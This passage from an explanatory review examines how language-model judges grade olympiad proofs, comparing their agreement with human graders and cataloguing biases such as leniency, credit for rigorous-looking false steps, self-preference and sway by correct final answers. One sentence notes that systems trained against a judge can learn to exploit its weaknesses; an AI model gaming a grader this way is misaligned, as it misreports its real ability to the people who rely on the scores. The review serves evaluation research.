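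The comparison isn't exact, because the 90.4% for humans comes from all the proofs with two graders, not from the 292 in the test. For much of the project, graders also saw a list of possible faults written by o4-mini, which might have brought their verdicts closer to a model's. The researchers compared o4-mini's agreement with graders before and after introducing the lists and found no significant change.

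The mix of solutions probably explains part of the difference between GPT-5's result and Grayzel's. IMO-GradingBench contains many nearly correct solutions, while borderline cases are rare in the Open Proof Corpus, so judges should agree with human graders more easily there.

### Agreement on the exact score

Judges do worse when they have to match the score itself. On Trojan-Bench, the best judge reached a weighted kappa of nearly 0.70, below the annotators' 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues take 0.70 as a minimum because researchers in educational testing have used it as the standard for automated scoring, but they acknowledge that other fields may need a different one.

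Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its pass/fail kappa was 0.72 in Grayzel's full test, and its weighted kappa in single runs on Trojan-Bench was between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on the prompt. The two kinds of kappa are not directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect Trojan-Bench to be harder.

The solutions in Trojan-Bench are correct proofs with inserted errors, so most of the text is right and the judge has to find a local fault in a convincing argument. Many of the failures models produce on their own are easier to spot, such as o3 trying only linear functions. Trojan-Bench also has an unusually large share of scores in the middle of the scale, where graders have the most trouble.

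Agreement also depends on the kind of error inserted. When Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors into proofs of the same six problems, judges' weighted kappas were on average 0.07 higher than on proofs where people had inserted the errors. But neither their study nor Grayzel's compares inserted errors with natural ones on the same problems. The exact kappas are also uncertain because there were only 48 solutions.

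Inserted errors can't be the whole explanation, because judges also fall short of human graders on the natural errors in ProofBench. With both documents, o3 scored within one point of the expert on 76.5% of solutions, 11 percentage points below the experts' rate of agreement with each other. With neither document, its rate was 49.5%.

A judge can be poor at exact scores and still make reasonable pass/fail decisions. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an olympiad problem solver with a deliberately strict built-in judge called Momus. They compared Momus with ProofAutoGrader on IMO-GradingBench, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for both. Only ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution.

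Their four-way accuracy is the share of solutions that the judge puts in the correct category, using Luong and colleagues' four categories (7, 4–6, 1–3 and 0). The other figures in the table follow from the error rates that Dang and colleagues report for a cutoff of six.

| Judge | Four-way accuracy | False passes | False fails | Pass agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofAutoGrader | 59.4% | about 209 | about 21 | 77% | 0.55 |
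| Momus | 28.1% | about 113 | about 89 | 80% | 0.56 |

Momus put fewer than half as many solutions in the right category as ProofAutoGrader did, but its pass/fail decisions agreed with the human graders' slightly more often. In many of its category errors, it confused a 0 with a score from 1 to 3, which doesn't affect whether a solution passes. Merging those two categories raises Momus's accuracy to 53.7% and ProofAutoGrader's to 73.5%.

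### Why correlations between averages are so high

ProofAutoGrader, whose pass agreement with human graders was 77%, also had correlations with them above 0.9. Those correlations were between average scores for each model, not scores for single solutions. Luong and colleagues had 14 public models attempt the 60 problems in IMO-ProofBench, then averaged the judge's scores and the human scores for each model. The correlation between these averages was 0.96 for the 30 basic problems and 0.93 for the 30 advanced ones.

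Averaging removes much of the judge's error. Suppose its scores are typically off by 2 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors on different problems are independent. The typical error in an average over 30 problems is then 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. On the advanced problems, the models' human averages ranged from 0.2 points per problem for Claude Opus 4 to 4.6 for Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold). An error of 0.37 points is small compared with that range, so it hardly changes the models' order. Consistent leniency doesn't average out, but it doesn't lower the correlation if it raises every model's average by the same amount.

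On the advanced problems, Luong and colleagues also compared averages for 170 internal systems that Google built while preparing for the 2025 IMO. The correlation fell to 0.87. Many of these systems were probably similar in ability, which would make the judge's remaining errors matter more.

A correlation of 0.93 therefore shows that ProofAutoGrader can distinguish weak models from strong ones, but it gives little evidence about whether a particular grade of 6 is right. Luong and colleagues acknowledge the effect of averaging and recommend that people review the judge's grades.

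### Reference solutions and newer judges

Luong and colleagues also tested judges on single solutions, without reference solutions or guidelines. The best judge, o3, put 54.0% of the IMO-GradingBench solutions in the right category, where random guessing would get about 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3%. The same model scored 59.4% as ProofAutoGrader in Dang and colleagues' test, so the reference material seems to account for about 15 points.

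Giving judges a reference solution made little difference to their accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus. When Dekoninck and colleagues supplied one, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 2.7 points and o3's rose by 2.8. None of the changes across the eight judges tested was statistically significant.

This is probably because these judges only had to decide whether a proof was correct, which they can sometimes do by finding one bad step. A judge choosing between the four categories must also know how much of the problem the solver has finished, and a reference solution helps with that. The problems in IMO-GradingBench may also be harder for the judges to solve unaided.

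Naik and colleagues tested newer models as pass/fail judges without reference solutions. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A judge that rejects everything scores 50%, however many of the proofs are flawed. Across three collections of graded proofs, the judges ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. Grayzel's three cheap judges, which had a reference solution, scored between 84% and 86% on all of IMO-GradingBench, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different cutoffs and prompts.

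The larger difference between cheap and expensive models was in consistency. Naik and colleagues ran each judge three times with the same prompt and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The least consistent expensive model was 7.6 percentage points ahead of the most consistent open model.

A bad prompt could hurt even strong models. A prompt that required strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs. For small models, the 12-call voting system described earlier improved both measures. On ProofBench it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Running the best single prompt 12 times did not work as well.

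Newer models are also better judges. ProofAutoGrader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a pass agreement of about 77% and a kappa of 0.55. With nearly the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% and 0.66 in Grayzel's study. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the second result comes from a sample of 200, but other evidence also points to an improvement. The older results for judges without references probably understate what current models can do.

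### Disputed grades

All these measures treat the human grade as correct. Grayzel tested this assumption by having GPT-5.5 regrade solutions on which the humans and the cheap judges disagreed. Here, a solution counted as passed by the judges only if all three passed it. Under this rule, the judges disagreed with the humans on 121 of the 1,000 solutions, with 45 false passes and 76 false fails.

In these 40 cases, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18.

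| Disagreement | Regraded | GPT-5.5 agreed with human | GPT-5.5 agreed with judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges pass, human fails | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Judges fail, human passes | 15 | 7 | 8 |

If GPT-5.5 was always right, the human pass/fail decision was wrong in nearly half of the disputed cases. Extending those proportions to all 121 disagreements gives about 59 wrong human decisions, or 6% of the benchmark. That is close to the 5% error rate Dekoninck and colleagues estimated for their own graders.

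But a 22 to 18 split is also about what chance would produce, so GPT-5.5 may have been unable to settle these cases. It is a language model using the same prompt as the judges, so it may make some of the same mistakes. Grayzel did not measure its accuracy on undisputed solutions. The test also can't detect cases where the human graders and the judges made the same error.

Grayzel concludes only that most of the disagreements are not obvious mistakes by the judges. GPT-5.5's explanations support this. The model usually accepted the broad argument and based its decision on one technical question, such as whether an IMO contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Competent human graders could disagree about that. A problem's marking scheme might settle it, but neither the judges nor GPT-5.5 had one.

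The human grade for a borderline solution depends partly on how much explanation the grader requires. Some of the judges' apparent errors come from requiring more or less than the human did. To find out how many, several human experts would have to regrade the disputed solutions, along with some undisputed ones, without knowing which were which.

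## Systematic errors of judge models

Random mistakes lead a judge to pass some bad solutions, fail some good ones, and often change its verdict on a second run. Many judges also make systematic mistakes. A judge may be too generous to every solution, or only to certain kinds, such as those that look rigorous or end with the right answer. A bias towards certain kinds is harder to notice because it may hardly change the average score the judge gives.

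### Leniency and harshness

Early judges were much too lenient. *Proof or Bluff?* describes a 2025 test in which three judges graded eleven models' solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. Each judge had a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded solution. The table shows average totals out of 42.

| Solver | Human graders | o4-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge |
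| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 |

The paper reports that judges inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. This matches o3-mini's grading of its own solutions, to which it gave 19.5 points and human graders gave 0.9. The factor is so large mainly because the human score is close to zero. On average, o3-mini gave about 2.4 points too many per problem, Claude 3.7 about 2.2 and o4-mini about 0.8.

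Current judges pass some solutions they should fail and fail some they should pass. Grayzel measured the bias of three cheap judges on 400 solutions from IMO-GradingBench. The false passes and false fails below cover all 1,000 solutions and are derived from the published error rates.

| Judge | Bias in points | False passes | False fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.51 | 183 | 16 |
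| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.02 | 120 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.79 | 63 | 64 |

A judge's average bias is a poor predictor of its errors at the pass mark. GPT-OSS had almost no average bias, yet it made three times as many false passes as false fails. DeepSeek gave too few points on average, but its false passes and false fails were evenly balanced. Taking points from solutions that would fail anyway lowers the average score without changing any verdicts. On ProofBench, however, DeepSeek's low scoring did affect its verdicts. It failed 37 of the 94 solutions that experts had passed, and made only 16 false passes.

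Whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient seems to depend more on the model than on the prompt. Ospanov and colleagues ran four judges on Trojan-Bench with three prompts each, and no judge switched between harsh and lenient. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too harsh by 0.69 to 1.15 points, while Kimi K2.5 was too lenient by 2.14 to 2.86.

Training can reduce the bias. Ospanov and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on solutions with planted errors and known scores. When the models were given both the reference solution and the marking scheme, the bias of the 9B model fell from +3.23 to +0.27 and that of the 27B model from +1.54 to +0.77. When given neither document, the 27B model was far too harsh before training, and its bias went from −3.40 to +0.21. The test solutions came from the same error-planting procedure as the training data, so the improvement may be smaller on ordinary solutions.

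A simpler remedy for a lenient judge is to run it several times and pass a solution only if every run passes it. With three runs, this raised GPT-OSS's pass agreement on Grayzel's sample of 200 from an average of 0.851 to 0.888, and Gemma's from 0.810 to 0.849. DeepSeek, which was not lenient at the cutoff, gained little.

Majority voting does less to correct leniency, because judges often make the same mistakes. Majority voting among Grayzel's three judges still produced 107 false passes on the full benchmark. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which tests judges outside mathematics, gives a formula for the effect of shared mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. By the formula, a correlation of 0.5 between their votes lowers this to 81.6%.

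### Differences by field

The same judge can be lenient in one branch of mathematics and harsh in another. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven judge models grade more than 1,300 model-written proofs in ten fields, and compared the scores with those of 48 experts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a proof passes at 0.9. The problems are at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, so the results may not carry over to olympiads.

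In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs on average 2.5 points too high on the seven-point scale (0.36 of the full scale), and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 2.1 points too high (0.30). In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were about one point too harsh, but DeepSeek-V3 was too lenient in at least one other field, by up to 1.4 points.

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judge models reward combinatorial arguments that look rigorous but are not. They also think that, in complex analysis, the experts accepted proofs that skipped routine steps, which the judge models required to be written out.

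Some of the difference in leniency between fields may reflect the quality of the proofs. A judge can't give a perfect proof too many points, so leniency shows up only on flawed proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the solvers, passed every problem on differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. A fair comparison would need proofs of similar quality in each field.

Even the judge that matched the experts best across fields, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. A stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems cited without derivation made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts, which was 0.67, compared with 0.69 under the ordinary rubric.

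On olympiad problems, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found ProofGrader's failures most frequent in algebra and geometry, at about 25% each. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge tested in one field, or at one level, will have the same bias elsewhere.

### Credit for the look of rigour

Judges sometimes give high scores to solutions that are well organised and use standard techniques but contain a false step. Luong and colleagues print an example from IMO-ProofBench. The task is to show that

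x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt

for all positive x, y, z and t that satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt.

Let S be the sum x + y + z + t and p the product xyzt. The solver correctly noted that S ≥ 4∜p, then "substituted" this into the condition 2S ≥ p to get 8∜p ≥ p. This doesn't follow, because knowing that 2S is at least 8∜p and at least p doesn't determine which of those two is larger. If x = 20 and the other three numbers are 1, the condition holds because 46 ≥ 20, but 8∜20 is about 16.9, which is less than 20.

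The false step amounts to claiming that p is never more than 16. If p is at most 16, the result follows because the sum of the squares is at least 4√p, which is at least p. For larger p, the proof needs a different argument. Since S is at least p/2, the sum of the squares is at least S²/4 ≥ p²/16, which is more than p.

The human grader gave the solution 0, but ProofAutoGrader repeated the false substitution, accepted it, and gave 7. Its prompt had warned about solutions that only appear correct, so a warning isn't enough to prevent this error.

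Ma and colleagues found similar failures when they read 50 solutions where two of ProofGrader's five runs differed from the human score by at least two points. Overscoring and underscoring were about equally common, at 10.8% and 12.2%, or 47 and 53 solutions if these are shares of all 435 in ProofBench.

ProofGrader typically overscored solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated machinery, even when their central claims were false. It also graded fatal errors as missing justification, which can easily produce a false pass. For example, under the scheme for USAMO 2025 Problem 2, a solution that doesn't justify its reduction can still get 6, so a judge that grades a false reduction as an unjustified one may pass the proof.

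Excessive attention to small details caused many of the low scores. ProofGrader penalised early missteps in otherwise correct proofs, counted one flaw twice, or required justification for very small steps. A proof that deserves a 6 gets a 5 and fails if a one-point flaw is counted twice.

Presentation may also affect scores, even when it has little to do with rigour. In *Proof or Bluff?*, o3-mini gave its highest total of the eleven solvers to QwQ, which humans had given 1.2 points, and its lowest totals to Flash-Thinking and Grok 3. The paper suggests that QwQ's simple solutions were easier to follow, while the other two often wrote several attempts or presented their work chaotically. Nobody tested this by rewriting the same solutions in different styles.

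Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical notation in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so notation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect, which suggests that a stronger judge may avoid the problem.

Systems trained against a judge can learn to please it by exploiting weaknesses like these.

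### Harshness towards unexpected methods

A judge may also fail a good solution because the reference material doesn't include its method. The best-documented case is the geometry solution with the incomplete lemma, which a human marked 6 and ProofAutoGrader marked 0.

Judges don't always give a lower score for an unfamiliar method. The false inequality proof also used a different method from its reference solution, a direct argument instead of a contradiction, and the judge praised it as an equally valid approach.

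This bias can only cause false fails, and it seems to be uncommon. In the test by Dang and colleagues, ProofAutoGrader failed about 21 of the 341 solutions that humans had passed. Even if all of them used an unexpected method, they would be only about 6% of the passing solutions.

The bias could still matter for solvers that tend to depart from the reference solution. Lemmata's *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, a blog post about Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs, observes that the model often used a more laborious method than the published solution. The obvious remedies are the flexible grading instructions and multiple reference solutions described earlier. Researchers can also have a person check any failed solution that the judge describes as using a different method.

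### Preference for a model's own family

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overscore its own solutions or those of related models. A judge may score its own solutions higher simply because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias by comparing the judge's scores for its own solutions with independent judgments of them.

Ma and colleagues made this comparison on ProofBench, where the judges had both the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table shows each judge's bias in points.

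| Judge | o3's solutions | Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions | DeepSeek-R1's solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Ma and colleagues find self-preference in Gemini and R1, which overscored their own solutions most, but not in o3, which underscored its own.

All three judges overscored Gemini's solutions, so self-preference can't fully explain Gemini's +1.42. Gemini also wrote the marking schemes, and its solutions may have resembled them.

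A fairer comparison allows for how lenient each judge is overall and how leniently all the judges treat each solver. Gemini's average bias as a judge is 0.59, the judges' average bias towards its solutions is 0.90, and the average across the whole table is 0.43. Without self-preference, Gemini's bias when grading itself should be about 0.59 + 0.90 − 0.43 = 1.06, but it is 0.36 higher. The same calculation gives an excess of 0.23 for R1 and 0.18 for o3. All three may have favoured their own solutions slightly, though with only 145 solutions per solver, differences this small could be due to chance.

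*Proof or Bluff?* reports a much larger effect for o4-mini, which gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points after allowing for the human scores. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also gave OpenAI's models 8.1% more points, and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, gave them 3.7% fewer, so bias towards models from the same company can't explain all of these differences.

Newer studies of mathematical proofs find little self-preference. On ProofBench, Grayzel's DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge passed fewer solutions than the experts did for every solver: about 4 fewer for DeepSeek-R1, 7 fewer for Gemini and 10 fewer for o3. The smaller gap for DeepSeek-R1 fits self-preference, but the sample is too small to establish it. Gonzalez and colleagues estimate same-family effects between −0.014 and +0.033 on their scale, or at most about a quarter of a point out of 7. In *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models try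 to prove false statements, judges from OpenAI and xAI gave the solvers almost identical scores.

Hiding the solver's name probably won't remove self-preference where it exists. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the effect. A judge may instead favour reasoning that resembles its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This would let bad solutions pass, and using a judge from another model family should help.

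The blog Lemmata gives an anecdotal example. The problem, from the 2024 Putnam competition, is to find all positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The answer is n = 1. For n ≥ 3, a, b and c must all be even, which is impossible after dividing out common factors. OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrongly applied this argument to n = 2. It then gave its own solution full marks in four runs out of four, while DeepSeek-R1 found the error in two of four. The roles reversed when the models judged an inadequate solution by R1. Two solutions are far too few to establish a pattern, and the flawed argument still led to the right answer, which may have influenced the judge.

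### Sway by a correct final answer

Researchers who use a cutoff to reject coincidentally correct answers need a judge that grades those solutions reliably. The most damaging error for this purpose would be to overrate a bad argument because its answer is right.

Suppose a judge grades 200 solutions. Half have wrong answers and should fail. The other half have right answers, but only 70 of these are sound, and the other 30 reach the answer by coincidence and should also fail. One judge wrongly passes a tenth of the bad solutions, 10 with wrong answers and 3 with coincidental ones. A second judge wrongly passes 13 solutions, all with coincidental answers. If neither judge fails a sound solution, both have a pass agreement of 93.5%. Checking the answers separately removes 10 of the first judge's false passes and none of the second's. If the second judge passed all 30 coincidental answers, its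 verdicts would be the same as those from grading the final answer alone.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which compares judges on many kinds of bias, lists this one as "fallacy oversight". The most direct evidence comes from Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*. They took 720 correctly answered solutions to short-answer problems and made four altered copies of each:

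- one with a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning, but the right final answer
- one without the last quarter of the reasoning, but with the right final answer
- one with a wrong final answer and the reasoning unchanged
- one with the same wrong answer wherever the right one had appeared

Three judges then approved or rejected every version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and a small model trained from DeepSeek-R1 approved 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, respectively, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the versions with a wrong number in the middle. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The first two judges approved far fewer versions when only the final answer was wrong, but somewhat more when the reasoning contained the same wrong answer. The small judge approved most of the versions with wrong answers.

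An olympiad grader might also forgive one wrong number in a long solution, so that edit alone is weak evidence of bias. The deleted reasoning is stronger evidence, although the last part of a model's working may only repeat earlier checks. The contrast with the wrong final answers is stronger still, because those copies contained the whole argument, and under Chen's 2021 scheme an otherwise correct proof with a wrong final list still gets 6.

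The first two judges seem to have checked mainly whether the answer agreed with the reasoning, which differs a little from favouring an answer because it is right. An olympiad judge with a reference solution has the right answer, so either tendency could affect its grade. Taşaltı and colleagues also cite work by Sun and colleagues (2026), in which leading models accepted as flawless up to half of a set of solutions that had right answers but invalid reasoning. Neither experiment used the 0–7 scale, so the size of the effect at a cutoff of six is unknown.

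This bias could also make newer solvers' reasoning look better than it is. Taşaltı and colleagues gave solvers many attempts at each problem and measured how often at least one attempt reached the right answer, and how often at least one reached it with reasoning the judge approved. The gap between the two rates averaged 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of solvers and 4.1 for a newer one. Better reasoning would narrow the gap, but so could a judge that approved reasoning mostly because the final answer was right.

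Evidence from individual olympiad solutions is only anecdotal. Lemmata had Gemini 2.5 Pro review its own solution to a 2024 IMO problem about a snail crossing a board. The model found a gap but called it minor, and the blogger wondered whether it was more lenient because the final answer was correct. On another problem from the same contest, Gemini wrongly assessed its answer as correct but still rejected the proof.

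Judge models may make fewer errors when separate judges assess the answer and the reasoning. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) first used one judge for both, and its verdicts agreed poorly with human ones on 80 solutions. The researchers then used one judge for the answer and four others that each looked for one type of reasoning error. This system reached an F1 score of 0.93, where F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives found, and 1 is perfect. They had used the same 80 solutions to develop the system, so the score may be somewhat too high. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found no benefit from judging a proof step by step, so the improvement may have come from giving each judge one type of error to look for.

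## When pass/fail is enough and when the full scale is needed

Even with an unbiased judge, researchers must choose between averaging scores and counting passes. Suppose one model scores 0 or 7 at random, equally often, and another scores 3 or 4 equally often. Both average 3.5 points, but with a cutoff of six, the first passes half the time and the second never passes.

A contest organiser would want the average score, because it predicts a model's total points. Both models can expect 21 points on a six-problem paper. Someone who needs a finished proof would want the pass rate instead, and would choose the first model. In four independent attempts at a problem, it has a 15 in 16 chance of scoring at least one 7, while the second model never scores above 4.

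Models with the same pass rate can also differ in how badly they fail. A third model that scores 7 and 5 equally often has the same pass rate as the first model, but its average is 6. Many of its failures may need only a small repair, while the first model's failures contain nothing worth keeping. Researchers can avoid choosing between the pass rate and the average by publishing how many solutions received each of the eight scores, since readers can calculate both from those counts.

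### How much information the cutoff discards

Statisticians call this kind of reduction *dichotomising* a measurement. Suppose X is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we record only whether X is above or below 0. The correlation between X and this record is the average absolute value of X, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80. If X has a linear relationship with something else, such as hours of training, using the record instead of X shrinks that correlation by the same factor. A researcher then needs about 57% more data to detect a weak relationship equally well, because the inverse square of √(2/π) is π/2, or about 1.57. The further the cut is from the middle, the more data the researcher needs.

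Proof scores don't follow a bell curve. If every solution scored 0 or 7, reducing scores to pass/fail would lose no information, but 28% of ProofBench scores lie between 2 and 5. If every score were at the midpoint of its band (0–1, 2–5 or 6–7), the correlation between score and pass/fail verdict would be about 0.85. For a bell curve with the same share of passes, it would be about 0.71.

Pass/fail grading loses the most information when nearly all solutions fall on one side of the pass mark. For example, if a weak model improves from 1 point to 4 on every hard problem, its pass rate on those problems is still zero.

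### Verdicts near the line

Suppose a share p of competent graders would pass a solution. Two graders chosen at random then disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.95, they disagree about 10% of the time, and if p is 0.5, they disagree half the time.

On a 60-problem test, changing one score from 5 to 6 raises the pass rate by 1/60 but the share of points earned by only 1/420. Changing a 2 to a 3 raises the share of points by the same amount and leaves the pass rate unchanged. The share of points is therefore steadier when many solutions are nearly correct, and the pass rate is steadier when graders mostly disagree about how much credit a failed attempt deserves.

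### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

The best-known evidence for the full scale comes from an experiment by Ma and colleagues. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. They then used several o3-based judges to pick the best proof for each problem. The table shows the average score the experts gave the chosen proofs.

| How the proof was chosen | Average score |
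| --- | --- |
| Judge that answers "Correct" or "Incorrect" | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader, scoring 0–7 | 4.14 |
| Best possible choice | 4.62 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to ties. A judge that calls five proofs correct cannot rank them, so it may pick one worth 5 when another is worth 7. Ties among rejected proofs matter too. In a later study of the same proofs, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues note that only 14 of the 29 problems have any proof with a human score of at least 6. On each of the other 15, a perfect pass/fail judge would reject all 16 proofs and have to choose at random.

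Choosing the best proof for every problem earns about 134 points in total, and the 14 problems with a passing proof can supply at most 98 of them. The other 15 problems, where every proof fails, therefore supply at least 36 points, or 1.2 of the 4.62 average per problem.

But ties can't explain the whole gap. A perfect judge with a cutoff of six would pick a proof worth at least 6 on each of the 14 problems, which alone gives an average of 2.90. The actual pass/fail judge scored 2.48, so it must have made mistakes or applied a different standard of correctness.

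Besides using a different scale, ProofGrader had a marking scheme and took the median of five runs, while the pass/fail judges had at most a reference solution. Ma and colleagues found that a 0–7 judge without a marking scheme or reference solution chose much worse proofs than 0–7 judges that had a scheme. The scale therefore accounts for only part of the difference between 2.48 and 4.14.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues tested pass/fail judging under more favourable conditions, with GPT-OSS-120B and a large Qwen3 model as judges and 32 judgements averaged for each proof. They also added 60 problems from the Open Proof Corpus, with eight proofs each. With this much repetition, the 0–7 prompt had no consistent advantage in finding a correct proof. It did better only when they measured the score of the chosen proof, which suggests it was better at finding the best of the incorrect proofs.

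Repeating the pass/fail grading breaks most ties between plausible proofs, because one may pass 31 times out of 32 and another only 20. It can't separate two proofs that fail every time, even if one deserves 4 and the other 0. The original set had only 29 problems, so a single problem changes the success rate by more than three percentage points, and a modest advantage for either scale could have gone unnoticed.

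### Asking for a verdict or applying a cutoff

The pass/fail judge in the selection experiment decided directly whether each proof was correct, without giving a score. Researchers can instead ask for a score from 0 to 7 and apply the pass mark themselves. The two methods can give different verdicts on the same proof.

A conference poster by Ma and colleagues describes a proof for Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO that experts had marked 6. The 0–7 judge also gave it 6, for a sound argument with a minor arithmetic slip. The pass/fail judge rejected the proof, pointing to an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim. The poster presents this as an argument for fine scoring, since pass/fail grading rejected a nearly correct proof. But a cutoff of six applied to the fine score would have passed it. The pass/fail judge rejected the proof largely because it took the word "correct" to exclude a proof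 with a small error.

If the judge gives a score first, the prompt can define what a 6 allows, and anyone who prefers another cutoff can apply it later without running the judge again. A direct pass/fail verdict may still be better if the only question is whether a proof is free of errors.

### The case for fewer grades

A pass rate is easier to interpret than an average score. If a model passes 40% of its problems, readers know roughly what it achieved, whereas an average of 2.8 could come from many partial solutions or a few complete ones. Pass/fail grading also avoids most arguments about partial credit, such as whether an unfinished proof deserves 2 points or 3.

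Judges may also agree better with people when they have fewer grades to choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on long reports by AI research tools, not on proofs. Three judge models decided whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion on a list written by experts. Their agreement with human graders, measured by macro F1 (the F1 score calculated for each grade and then averaged), was between 0.53 and 0.57. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when "partially satisfied" was merged with "not satisfied".

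Part of that gain is automatic, because guessing is easier with fewer options. If all grades were equally common, random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two. With three grades, the judges' average score was about 32% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with about 46% with two. By this rough calculation, the improvement is real but smaller than it looks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit added ambiguity without separating the systems any better, and the three research tools ranked in the same order with two grades as with three.

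*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that the choice of numbers on a scale matters, as well as how many there are. In the study, 12 people and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from tests of conversation, summaries, moral choices and similar tasks, again with no proofs. Human and model ratings agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10.

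All raters could use fractions on every scale, so a shortage of scores can't explain the difference. Li, Zhao and colleagues didn't test a pass/fail scale, but they cite earlier work in which people rating written language were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones, the opposite of the pattern in *ResearchRubrics*. Neither study can establish which kind of scale gives more consistent grades for olympiad proofs, where a marking scheme gives each point a specific meaning.

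### Using both in one system

A system that searches for proofs needs a yes/no decision to determine when to stop, and a ranking to choose which failed attempts to improve. NVIDIA's Nemotron system for the 2026 IMO used both, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* explains. During the search, two versions of the model each judged every proof eight times, scoring it 0, 0.5 or 1. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 scores were 1. If it accepted none, it tried to repair up to 16 of the proofs with the best average scores.

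NVIDIA's researchers later tested this rule on 300 proofs, counting a proof as correct if three outside models jointly gave it 7. The published rates imply the following counts.

| Favourable judgements required | Correct proofs accepted, of 123 | Incorrect proofs accepted, of 177 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 |
| 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 |
| 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 |

A rule that rejects 100 of 123 correct proofs suits a search, though it would be useless for measuring a pass rate. If the rule accepts a bad proof, the search ends with the wrong result. Rejecting a good proof usually only delays the search, because the proof keeps its high average score and can still be revised or submitted.

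To choose among up to three finalists for each problem, the system switched to the full 0–7 scale and averaged 48 scores. Averaging couldn't remove errors that the judges shared. At the end of the contest, the system's estimate of its own score was about 32 points and the outside models' estimate was similar, but the official graders gave it 30.

### How proof-training systems reward solutions

Developers also use judge scores to train models by reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to one problem, a judge gives each a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a group of G solutions with rewards r₁ to r_G and mean reward r̄, the *advantage* of solution i is

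Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + δ),

where std is the standard deviation and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

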